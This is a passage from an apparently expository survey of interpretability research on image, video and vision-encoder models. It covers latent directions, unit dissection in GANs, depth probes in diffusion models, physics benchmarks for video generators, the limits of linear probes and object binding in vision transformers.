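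More recent work has studied h-space in models that remove noise from a compressed version of the image, as many text-to-image systems do. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), the h-space activations for images in different artists' styles form separate clusters at every stage of noise tested. This supports the stability of h-space across steps, but the evidence concerns artistic style rather than faces, and styles can differ in features as simple as colour. H-space exists only in denoisers that have a U-Net's narrow point, so diffusion models with other designs need separate tests.

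### Comparing types of generator

Gender and age directions appear in several kinds of generator. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) used *stitching* to test whether the generators organise faces in the same way. They encoded an image with one model, used a linear map to convert its code into the latent space of another, and generated an image from the converted code with the second model. If the map preserves the content of the image, the two spaces hold much of the same information in forms that differ only by a linear transformation.

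They compared five models trained on CelebA: a GAN, a diffusion model, two kinds of autoencoder (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) and a normalizing flow, which turns noise into an image through reversible steps. They fitted each map on 9,000 images. Their baseline was a "random encoder" that assigned each image an arbitrary vector.

The flow and one of the autoencoders stitched well to the other models. The second autoencoder and the diffusion model did only slightly better than the random encoder. The diffusion model's result is not evidence about h-space, because Badrinath and colleagues used the noised image itself as the latent code. The GAN produced a plausible face from every code it received, so the test of a map is whether the face resembles the original image.

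Badrinath and colleagues trained linear probes to predict CelebA's 40 labels from one model's codes, then checked whether the probes gave the same answers for codes mapped in from another model. Agreement was highest for "male" and related labels, such as heavy makeup. In the flow model, probe accuracy for these labels hardly changed after the first of 26 rounds of training. The researchers suggest that models represent an attribute similarly when it accounts for much of the variation in the images or when similar numbers of images have and lack it. GANSpace's first component, which corresponds to gender, fits the first explanation.

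They also propose that as generators improve, their latent spaces may converge on an optimal representation of the data. The experiment gives this limited support. All five models learned from the same photographs, so the agreement may reflect CelebA's particular mix of hairstyles and makeup more than anything general about faces. The random encoder is also an easy baseline to beat because it contains no information about the image. A stricter baseline would use the pixels, and the diffusion model comes close to this because its "code" is an image covered in noise. Mapping from that code still preserved gender-related labels, so some of the gender information the generators share may be readable, at least roughly, from the images without any generator.

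## Objects and depth in image generators

Most photographs of faces show one head in the middle of the frame, but a picture of a street or a room contains many objects at different places and distances. Researchers who study scene generators therefore look for codes tied to locations in the image as well as directions that change the whole picture. They have found units in GANs that represent kinds of objects, and a rough map of depth in a diffusion model. But image and video generators also make errors of geometry and physics that an accurate model of a scene would rule out.

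### Units that match objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied GANs that each generated one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or bedrooms. Each unit in these networks outputs a small grid of numbers, with one number for each region of the image. The fourth layer has 512 units with 8 × 8 grids, so each number covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide.

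The later layers draw the picture from these grids alone, so the grids must contain information about every visible object. Finding a tree in them with a probe would not be surprising. Bau and colleagues instead asked whether each kind of object depends on a small group of units.

To match units with objects, they enlarged a unit's grid to the size of the picture and marked the area where its activity exceeded a threshold. A separate network, trained on labelled scenes, outlined the objects in the same picture. They then computed, over many pictures, the *intersection over union*:

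IoU = (area inside both regions) / (area inside at least one of them).

One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. For comparison, two regions of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of 0.33. In that unit's layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a layer of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas.

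These counts depend on a lenient criterion. A unit counted if its IoU was above 0.05 and it classified at least three quarters of the pixels correctly. Two regions of equal size reach an IoU of 0.05 by sharing about a tenth of their area. To check the labels, Bau and colleagues had people describe the regions that most activated each of the 512 units in a layer of the living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The other 311 units fell short of that level of agreement. The automatic method gave confident labels to 154 of the 201, and raters judged 149 of those labels accurate.

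Hardly any units in the first layer matched objects. Matches were most common in the middle layers, while late layers mostly had units for materials, edges and colours. The number of matching units also grew during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain them.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports 19 units for whole objects and 41 for parts of objects in one layer of a network that generates images of kitchens. The activity of a window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. But the network also produced large windows while that unit was inactive, so other units must be able to produce them.

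### Switching units off and forcing them on

A unit can match trees without helping to draw them. To test this, Bau and colleagues switched units off by setting their output to zero, or forced them on by setting it to their average level where the object is present. The effect of a group of units on an object class is

effect = E[area of the class with the units on] − E[area of the class with the units off],

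averaged over pictures and locations. For each class, they searched for the units with the largest effect and kept the top 20 of 512.

Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. But windows were hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training picture of that type of scene contains it.

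For the 2020 study, researchers chose the 20 units in the church generator that best matched trees. Switching them off reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures, while the buildings stayed and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. Some tree pixels remained, so other units also helped draw trees. The effect probably isn't general damage from losing 20 units, because in the earlier study, switching off 20 random units barely changed a standard measure of image quality, from 43.16 to 43.17.

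Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this to mean that the generator had computed parts of the building that the trees hid. A simpler possibility is that the later layers filled the gap with wall once the signal for trees was gone, as they would for any region next to a building. In that case, no part of the network represented the hidden wall while the trees were there.

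Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 door units at one grid location at a time. On a building, this often produced a door that suited it in size, orientation and material, and it worked best where there was already a window. It produced almost nothing in the sky or on a tree.

Bau and colleagues traced the change in the door units through the later layers to see where it was lost. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at the twelfth, but it grew more on buildings than in the sky or near trees. The later layers therefore respond to the door units in combination with what the other units encode about the surroundings. Bau and colleagues describe this as a veto on doors in the wrong place, but they leave open how it works. The network may need both door and building activity to draw a door, since the two always went together in training. That would keep doors out of the sky without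 a separate rule against them.

### Depth inside a model trained on flat images

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for representations of depth in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. In this *latent diffusion model*, the denoiser works on a compressed version of the picture, and a second network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), turns the result into pixels. The version they used had learned from flat images without depth information.

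The researchers generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and discarded unsuitable ones, such as corrupted pictures and flat comic art. They used 246 of the remaining 617 to fit the probes and 371 to test them. Generated scenes have no true depth to measure, so two other networks supplied the labels. One outlined the most eye-catching object in the foreground, and the other estimated how near each pixel was relative to the rest. The probes' scores therefore measure agreement with these networks' estimates.

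The probes were linear and used the same weights at every location, so they could not memorise a typical layout, such as an object in the middle with the nearest ground at the bottom, unless the activations encoded position. Chen and colleagues scored the foreground probe with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and labelled foregrounds divided by the sum of their areas. They scored the depth probe with the root mean square error (RMSE).

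| What the probe reads | Foreground, Dice (higher is better) | Depth, RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| VAE, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Training accounts for most of the denoiser's advantage, since the random-weight figures come from the untrained network's best layer. When Chen and colleagues gave the VAE the finished compressed picture, a probe on its activations found the foreground fairly well but still did badly on depth, so the compressed picture does not explain the advantage.

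Most of the improvement came in the first five steps. The probe could outline the main object at the second step and the layout of a hotel room at the fifth, when the decoded picture still looked like noise to a person. The network that supplied the depth labels failed on the hotel room's decoded pictures until the eleventh step.

This comparison may exaggerate how much earlier information appears in the activations than in the picture. Chen and colleagues decoded the partly denoised picture, which still contains noise that the model's estimate of the finished picture leaves out. The model computes that estimate from the same activations at each step, so comparing the activations with the estimate is fairer. Ghorbani (2026) did this for models that generate human movement in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*. With the usual baselines, the layers seemed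 to contain information about balance and whether the body was in the air before the estimate did. Once Ghorbani tuned all the probes in the same way, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved the predictions by at most 0.01. Early in denoising, one model's layers did add about 0.08 in R², but this gain faded in later steps. If Stable Diffusion behaves similarly, its early depth map is real, but most of it may also be visible in the model's early estimate of the picture.

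### Moving the object by changing the activations

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the information. They moved the outline of the foreground object by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide. During the first five steps, they adjusted the denoiser's activations until the probe's output showed the object in the new place. They left the text prompt, the starting noise and all the weights unchanged, and let the model finish the picture.

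They did this about 1,850 times. The object in the new picture overlapped the moved outline with a median Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. The baseline is this high because a large object overlaps its shifted outline. A square 320 pixels wide, moved 105 pixels both horizontally and vertically, still covers 45% of its old area.

To test depth, the researchers shifted the whole depth map and changed the activations in the first three denoising steps. The median error between the new picture's depth and the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture. Changing the foreground code late in denoising did not move the object, which fits the probe evidence that the layout forms early.

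These results are good evidence that the later computation responds to the foreground and depth codes. The depth code also does well on the conditions that Li and colleagues set for a world model. A linear probe can't read it from the noisy input, or read it accurately from the finished compressed picture, and changing it changes the scene. However, Chen and colleagues compared each edited picture with the original, but not with control pictures made after random changes of the same size.

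The researchers also added a second object to a few pictures and increased its depth in the model's internal representation. The new object appeared farther away, sometimes blurred or smaller. The change in size is weaker evidence of perspective than it seems, because the researchers had already shrunk the distant object in the depth map that the probe's output was supposed to match.

### Shadows and vanishing points

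If a generator encodes depth, we might expect its pictures to follow the geometry of perspective. Parallel edges in a scene, such as the two sides of a corridor, should meet at a single vanishing point when extended in the picture, and shadows should be consistent with where the light comes from. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and several other generators for these properties in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*.

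The researchers first trained an ordinary classifier to tell real from generated pictures by their pixels, and kept only the pictures it misclassified or was uncertain about. This removed pictures with obvious flaws in texture or colour. They then trained three more classifiers without giving them the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines, and the third only a map of the estimated perspective at each point.

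All three classifiers could still tell generated pictures from real ones. Their scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, where the score is the probability that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random real one, and guessing scores 0.5. On indoor pictures where the pixel classifier scored 0.51, the classifier that used lines scored 0.82. Only 2.2% of the hard indoor pictures from Stable Diffusion XL fooled all three. In one picture, two chairs cast shadows from different light sources.

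The scores don't measure how many pictures contain an impossible shadow. Generated pictures may differ from real ones in harmless ways, such as how many straight lines they contain. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of this kind separated generated pictures from real ones better than chance, but not as well as the trained classifiers did. Maps of the regions that most influenced the classifiers often highlighted visible errors, although these maps were selected examples. The generators date from around 2023, so the results don't show how often current ones make the same mistakes.

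### How a network can encode depth and draw impossible shadows

The two findings concern different models, but they would be compatible even in one model, because depth doesn't determine shadows. On level ground, an object of height h in sunlight at an angle e above the horizon casts a shadow of length h / tan e. All the shadows in a scene must be consistent with the same e and the same sun direction, but the depth map of the ground is the same whichever way the shadows fall. A network could therefore have a perfect depth map and still lack a single representation of the lighting. Chen and colleagues did not test for lighting and suggest it as a topic for later work.

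The depth representation is also coarse. The best probes read it from a 16 × 16 grid, so each value covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. An edge that is wrong by two degrees is 14 pixels off after 400 pixels. That is enough to spoil a vanishing point, but it is less than half the width of one square, so the probe's score would hardly change.

Sarkar and colleagues think the errors arise because correct perspective and shadows require precise coordination between distant parts of a picture. They compare this with the tendency of face generators to give a person two differently shaped earlobes. Each earlobe looks convincing alone, so the error is visible only when the two are compared. A door on a building is easier to generate because the wall that makes it plausible is right next to it.

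Training may also do little to make a generator's shadows exactly right, because a denoiser learns to reduce its average error over the whole picture, and a faint shadow at the wrong angle affects few pixels. Sarkar and colleagues speculate that more training pictures won't solve the problem and that generators need a different structure, but their experiments tested neither claim.

### Video generators and physical laws

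A video generator also has to draw how a scene changes, and a known physical law can determine what should happen next. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) trained diffusion models on simulated videos of simple two-dimensional shapes that move and collide according to classical mechanics. Given the first frames of a video, a model had to generate the rest, and the simulator supplied the correct continuation.

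The models generalised perfectly to new videos from the range covered in training. They improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements. They failed outside the training range, even with larger models and more data. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitated the most similar training example rather than learning a general law. Similarity depended most on colour, then size, then velocity, and least on shape. A model given a familiar colour on an unfamiliar shape should therefore tend to follow the training videos with that colour.

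These models were trained on artificial videos. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests commercial and research systems on real footage. It covers 66 scenarios in mechanics, fluids, optics, magnetism and heat. One shows a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The researchers filmed two takes of each scenario from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos.

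A model receives the first three seconds of a recorded experiment, or only the last frame of them, and generates the next five. Its score depends on how closely the generated video matches the real one in its pixels and in where, when and how much movement occurs. Each experiment was recorded twice, and the two takes differ slightly. A model would score 100% if its video were as close to the first take as the second take is. The best of the systems tested, which included Sora and Runway Gen 3, scored 29.5%. How realistic a system's videos looked was unrelated to its score.

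Some of that gap came from the benchmark. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked its 198 test videos and found unclear prompts for 69 and irrelevant movement in 59. Some prompts were wrong about what happened, so no model could have followed them correctly. The researchers fixed these problems, gave every video equal weight, and tested six newer models, including Sora 2. The models' rankings on the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.46, which corresponds to about four of the fifteen pairs of models changing places.

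The failures persist in the newer models with available scores. On the corrected benchmark, *K2V* (2026) lists 34.8 for Grok Imagine Video, 33.4 for Hunyuan Video 1.5 and 25.3 for P-Video, which rank seventh, ninth and seventeenth in its table. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier 29.5% because the scoring has changed. The K2V method plans how the scene will develop before generating the video, and the paper reports an improvement from doing so.

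On another benchmark, *Apple-π* (2026), newer video models do better on events governed by one law, such as gravity or the conservation of momentum, than on events in which one law takes over from another. In the latter, the position and speed at the end of one phase must carry over into the next. The models also do worse on real footage than on simulated scenes, although the laws are the same.

*Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) is more favourable about the newest systems. It reports that Google's Veo 3 generated a basketball bouncing downstairs whose motion is consistent with gravity and momentum. Such examples are compatible with the failures, since balls bouncing on stairs are probably common in training videos, and Kang's models were also accurate on familiar cases.

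### Physical plausibility inside video models

The activations of a video model may contain physical information that its videos don't show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) probed three video diffusion models with real and simulated clips. They ran the generation process backwards, from each clip to noise, to obtain the model's internal states for that clip. They then used linear probes on these states to classify the clips as physically possible or impossible.

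The probes reached 81.27% on average for the best model, a small version of Wan, and 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained to predict missing parts of videos. Linear probes did no better than chance on the compressed clips that the diffusion models take as input. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the models construct the information themselves, as a by-product of learning to remove noise.

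Ghorbani gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. Linear probes miss some information about plausibility in Wan 2.1's compressed videos, but it becomes readable after a single fixed nonlinear step. The input therefore contains the information, and the model may only make it easier to read. By Li and colleagues' definition, the representation could still count as learned, since linear probes don't find it in the input, but it is much less impressive if one simple step can extract it.

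Esmati and colleagues also tested which blocks of layers affect plausibility by adding noise to one block at a time and scoring the new video with their probes. A large drop in the score would show that a block matters for making plausible videos, but not that the network uses the plausibility signal, because the noise also damages everything else the block encodes. Chen's experiment on Stable Diffusion was more specific, because it changed the activations so that the probe's output would match a particular new position, then tested whether the object had moved there.

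## People and objects in pretrained image encoders

Other programs use the vectors from image encoders to label, search for or describe pictures. Any information in these vectors about a person or an object was already in the pixels in some form. Training can only change that form, for example by making a person's identity readable from a single unit or a weighted sum of units.

### Units for particular people

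CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them on pictures and captions from the internet so that the vector for a picture would lie close to the vector for its caption. Captions often name public figures, so being able to tell these people apart helps the image network match pictures to captions.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined individual units near the end of CLIP's image network. One unit responded to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character and pictures of the word "spider". A face unit in an older image classifier responded to photographs of people but not much to drawings or text.

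Donald Trump was the only person with his own unit in every CLIP model the researchers examined. They labelled about 650 pictures that activated this unit to different degrees. When the activity was more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% of the pictures related to Trump. Weaker activity was less specific, since the unit also responded to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him. The units for gender and age also respond to more than appearance. A gender unit responds to people who present as that gender and to concepts associated with it, much as the "man" direction in a face generator also added moustaches.

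CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units rather than a unit for each person. OpenAI's summary of the research, *multimodal neurons*, similarly reports that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco unit. Many units are also hard to label. In a sample of 50, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable, and another 18% responded to several different things.

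CLIP can classify a picture by the text written on it instead of the object it shows. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. This result doesn't show which units are responsible, because changing the picture changes the activity of many units at once.

### Why an untrained network can pass a probe

Most attributes have no unit of their own, so the evidence that encoders represent them comes mainly from linear probes. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that this test is too easy to pass. A probe can predict an attribute accurately even if the attribute accounts for very little of the variation in the vector, and this is possible even in an untrained network if it is wide enough.

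Suppose an untrained network has d units, each of which computes a random function ψ of the picture x. If an attribute z varies smoothly enough with the picture, it equals a weighted average over all the random functions that the network could have contained:

z(x) = E[β ψ(x)],

where β is the weight of each function. The network contains only d of these functions, but a linear probe can give them the same weights and average over them:

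ẑ(x) = (β₁ψ₁(x) + … + β_dψ_d(x)) / d.

This is an average over a random sample, so it gets closer to the true value as the sample grows. If no unit's output is larger than K and the root mean square of the weights is at most R, the expected squared error with d units is at most K²R²/d. With K = 1 and R = 5, this bound is 0.25 for 100 units and 0.025 for 1,000. Attributes that depend on fine details of the picture need larger weights, and therefore more units.

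Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the only attributes were the two coordinates of a point in a square. They converted each point into 256 random waves and passed these through a small network. A linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network only about 100 units wide. At a width of 1,024, trained and untrained networks both reached an R² of 1.000.

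The networks still arranged the points differently. After training with a penalty on large weights, the square formed a flat sheet in latent space. In the untrained network it formed a curved surface, and most of the curvature was unrelated to the directions the probe used. Hewitt and Liang's control task can't detect this difference, because it measures how much a probe can memorise rather than how the network arranges its vectors.

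### Three tests of how central an attribute is

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that the flat sheet should pass and the curved surface should fail. The first, *reverse predictivity*, turns the probe around. It predicts every number in the encoder's vector from the attributes, using a linear model, and asks what share of the vector's total variance the predictions explain:

R²(reverse) = 1 − (variance left unexplained) / (total variance).

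If a vector had 768 unrelated numbers with equal variance, and 12 of them were the attributes, a probe could read every attribute perfectly. But the attributes would explain only 12/768, or 1.6%, of the vector's variance.

Even a perfect representation of 12 attributes can't always reach a reverse predictivity of 1, because 12 attributes can explain variation along at most 12 directions. The upper limit is the share of variance in the first 12 principal components. Dividing reverse predictivity by this limit expresses it as a fraction of the highest possible value.

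*Spectral concentration* measures whether the leading principal components correspond to the attributes. It takes as many leading components as there are attributes, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the fraction of each component's variance that the attributes predict.

The third test, *style transfer*, fits a probe to pictures in one visual style and evaluates it on pictures in another style with the same underlying attributes. If the encoder represents position the same way in both styles, the probe should still work.

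In the simulation, reverse predictivity was 0.99 for the network trained with the weight penalty, 0.78 for the one trained without it, and about 0.2 for the untrained network. The two trained networks reported the coordinates equally accurately. Kutluozen and colleagues call a representation that passes these tests a "linear world model" only if the chosen attributes account for most of its variance. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model doesn't require that. None of the three tests shows whether the network uses the attributes.

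### People and animals in two drawing styles

To apply the tests to real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues created SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each scene layout is drawn in two styles. The animals are a dolphin and a turtle in AquaWorld, and two horses in WestWorld. Each style has 10,000 pictures. The attributes of interest are each figure's horizontal position and depth, which makes 12 numbers per scene.

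The main encoder was a medium-sized version of DINOv3, a *vision transformer* trained without labels. A vision transformer divides a picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each patch and a summary vector for the whole picture. The researchers probed the summary vector and the average of the patch vectors.

| Measure | Vector | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, R² | Summary | 0.88 | 0.33 |
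| Reverse predictivity | Summary | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | Summary | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Probe within one style, correlation | Patch average | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Probe across styles, correlation | Patch average | 0.65 | 0.23 |

A probe can predict the positions well from DINOv3, but the positions explain less than a fifth of the variance in its summary vectors. In AquaWorld alone, the positions explained 0.212 of the variance (the reverse predictivity), and the first 12 principal components explained 0.609. The positions therefore explained 0.212 / 0.609 = 0.35 of the attainable variance, compared with 0.05 in the untrained network.

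The untrained network's probe score of 0.33 is too low to be a fair baseline. Its vectors vary much less than the trained network's, so the fixed penalty on the probe's weights lowered its score more. When the researchers tuned the penalty, the untrained network scored 0.66 and the trained one 0.91. The reverse predictivity scores hardly changed.

Raw pixels are a harder baseline. A linear probe on pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than any probe on DINOv3. Every figure in SVG-World moves within its own lane, so the same few pixels always carry information about the same figure. In Garg's terms, the floor is above the encoder's score, so probing DINOv3 gives no evidence that it represents anything about position beyond what the pixels already provide. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, these positions would not count as learned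 either.

Reverse predictivity for the pixels was 0.17, or 0.42 of the attainable share. For the trained DINOv3, the fraction of the attainable share was lower for the summary vector (0.31) and slightly higher for the patch average (0.47). These figures are averages over the two styles. Training prevents much of the loss that random layers cause, but the positions take up a larger fraction of the patch average than of the pixels, and a smaller fraction of the summary vector.

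Transfer across styles is more persuasive evidence of learning, because a dolphin and a horse at the same position have different pixels. The trained network's advantage over the untrained one was about as large across styles (0.42) as within one style (0.41). Kutluozen and colleagues consider this their strongest sign that DINOv3 represents position independently of style. But correlation ignores errors of scale. For the summary vector, even after the researchers rescaled the transferred predictions, they explained only 16% of the variance in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other, compared with 1% to 2% for untrained networks. In CLIP, training raised the transfer correlation only from 0.31 to 0.34. A pixel baseline for transfer would help show how much of DINOv3's result depends on learned features.

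### Other encoders and photographs of faces

The SVG-World tests were repeated on six vision transformers, including three sizes of DINOv3. The figures below come from tuned probes on the models' summary vectors and are averaged over the two styles.

| Encoder | Probe, R² | Reverse predictivity | Fraction of attainable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 | 0.257 | 0.38 |
| DINOv3, medium | 0.91 | 0.188 | 0.31 |
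| DINOv3, large | 0.91 | 0.169 | 0.26 |

Before rounding, the probe scores rise from 0.855 for the small model to 0.914 for the large one. Positions are therefore slightly easier to read from the larger models, but they account for a smaller share of the variance, probably because larger models represent more of everything else in the picture. A researcher who looked only at the probe scores would wrongly conclude that position becomes more prominent with size.

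Kutluozen and colleagues also tested DINOv3 and CLIP on 20,000 photographs from CelebA, with its 40 yes-or-no labels as the attributes. The labels took up 0.28 to 0.36 of the attainable share in trained networks and 0.07 to 0.11 in untrained ones. These fractions somewhat exaggerate the difference because each score was divided by its upper limit, which was 0.61 to 0.69 for trained networks but close to 1 for untrained ones, whose vectors varied along only a few directions. Before this division, DINOv3's summary vector scored 0.170 and its untrained counterpart 0.067, a ratio of about 2.5 rather than 4.

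On some simple datasets, training lowers reverse predictivity. On dSprites, which shows a single shape on a plain background, the untrained DINOv3 scored 0.61 and the trained one 0.09. The shape's position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, and so also in the output of an untrained network that stays close to its input. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the encoder has learned the attributes. The result can also depend on how the experimenter codes the attributes as numbers. For two of the six combinations of encoder and benchmark, a different coding changed whether the trained or untrained network scored higher.

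Low scores are also compatible with a good representation. Suppose an encoder stores only the direction a person faces, as a point on a circle. If the experimenter records that direction as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, a linear model can't reproduce the point's position from the angle, and reverse predictivity is only about 0.30. Sparse codes can also score low. CLIP's Spider-Man unit would contribute little to the total variance because most pictures leave it inactive, yet it may be the network's best evidence about that character. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and conclude only that low scores rule out a linear representation dominated by the chosen attributes.

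They also doubt that a general-purpose encoder should have such a representation. An encoder used for many tasks benefits from representing texture, lighting and background as well as the 12 positions an experimenter happens to choose. The low scores therefore count against the claim that encoders organise pictures mainly around these attributes, but not against the weaker claim that encoders represent them. The researchers expect that interventions along directions that fail their tests will work on familiar pictures and less well on unfamiliar ones, but they haven't tested this.

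### Which patches belong to the same object

Fixed lanes also make SVG-World easier because an encoder doesn't have to work out which position belongs to which figure. Keeping track of which properties belong to which object is known as the *binding problem*. In an earlier set of pictures, where two cartoon faces could appear anywhere, probes on DINOv3 reached an R² of at most about 0.45 for each attribute, although with a single face they predicted its geometry almost perfectly.

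Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, studied a simpler part of the problem. They trained probes to take the vectors of two patches from the same photograph and predict whether the patches belong to the same object. Their best probe used the formula

score = xᵀWy + b,

where x and y are the patch vectors, W is a table of learned weights and b is a constant. The formula multiplies numbers from one patch by numbers from the other, so it can compare the two patches.

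The probe was right for 90.2% of pairs on the large version of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It was right for 84.2% on an encoder trained on labelled photographs, 82.9% on CLIP, and 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. All of these encoders are vision transformers, so the differences suggest that the signal depends on what the network learned as well as on its architecture.

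A linear probe did much worse, but it couldn't have solved the task in any network. It gives each patch a score and adds the two scores, so the total for a dog patch and a chair patch is always halfway between the totals for two dog patches and two chair patches. If the probe accepts both matching pairs, it has to accept the mixed pair too. We can therefore learn little about the encoder from its failure, although Li, Salehi and colleagues take it as evidence that the network stores the relation in a quadratic form. A more informative result is that the quadratic probe also beat probes that first assign each patch to a class, so the patch vectors contain more information about objects than their class.

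In a test picture with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, middle layers grouped patches of the same object, and late layers increasingly grouped all the cars together.

To test whether the network uses the signal, the researchers took the part of each patch vector that their probe reads and shuffled it between patches. A new segmentation model trained on the altered vectors scored 28.2% at outlining individual objects, down from 35.1%. DINOv2's own training error also rose, from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead replaced this part with its average over the correct object, the outlining score rose to 37.0%. These changes are in the direction expected if the signal mattered. However, the main results don't include a control that shuffles a different part of the vectors of equal size, and the researchers say they haven't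 established a causal link between binding and performance.

Part of the probe's success may also come from a simple cue. Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested this by measuring how the probe's answer changes with distance. For two patches of the same object, he fitted the probability that the probe calls them the same with

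P = a·exp(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level it approaches at long distances. In DINOv3, on a standard set of photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. CLIP showed a similar decline. In another set of photographs, accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest, mainly because large objects contain more distant pairs.

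Singal argues that the signal reflects more than proximity because it levels off at 0.44, above zero. But he trained his probe on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so 0.44 leans slightly towards "different". That score is evidence of binding only if equally distant patches of different objects score clearly lower.

The study's other main result is that the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than two objects of different classes. Matching the pairs for distance or object size did not remove the gap. Directly comparing the similarity of the patch vectors gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points. So the probe's "same object" predictions partly reflect whether two patches show the same kind of object, which matters most in pictures where the objects are alike. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, but its finding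 that MAE's signal is near chance agrees with the earlier work.

### Matching colours to shapes

Grouping patches is only part of binding. To describe a picture of a red square and a blue circle, a network also has to attach each colour to the right shape. CLIP is known to struggle with this when it matches pictures to captions. Suppose that the vector for an object is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and that the vector for a scene is the sum of its objects. The scene then becomes

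(red + square) + (blue + circle),

which equals the sum for a blue square and a red circle. The network can register all four properties and still be unable to tell the two scenes apart.

CLIP's image and text vectors each keep some information about which attributes belong to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) used linear probes to identify the attributes of particular objects in computer-drawn scenes. Accuracy on the image vectors was about 0.9 with two objects and about 0.6 with many, still well above chance. Accuracy on the text vectors stayed above 0.8. Much of CLIP's failure to pair attributes with objects therefore arises when it compares image vectors with text vectors.

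*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) offers an explanation. CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of its object vectors, but an object's vector is not a simple sum of vectors for its colour and shape. The rule for combining colour and shape is so complex that it doesn't carry over to unfamiliar objects, and the image and text networks don't learn the same version of it. Smaller models trained from scratch on artificial scenes learned to bind unfamiliar combinations once their training data covered enough combinations. This suggests that the problem lies in what CLIP learned rather than in its use of separate networks for images and text.

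These results also depend on the choice of vector and probe. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), the summary vector of a vision transformer encodes less than half of the information about which features belong together in a scene with several objects. Most of what it does encode has a quadratic form, which a linear probe would miss. The poor results for two cartoon faces may be partly due to the linear probe, so they don't show that DINOv3 fails to encode which features belong to which face.

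## Named people, places and tracked objects in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its input contains no maps or pictures, so a probe that reads a city's latitude from the model's activations can't be relying on pixels. But names contain clues ("Iowa's Dallas County" includes a state), and ordinary text contains a lot of information about which people and places belong together. The main difficulty is separating these clues from anything the network computes.

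### Coordinates and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They collected six datasets, each with about 20,000 to 40,000 entries. Three contained places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. The other three contained historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates.

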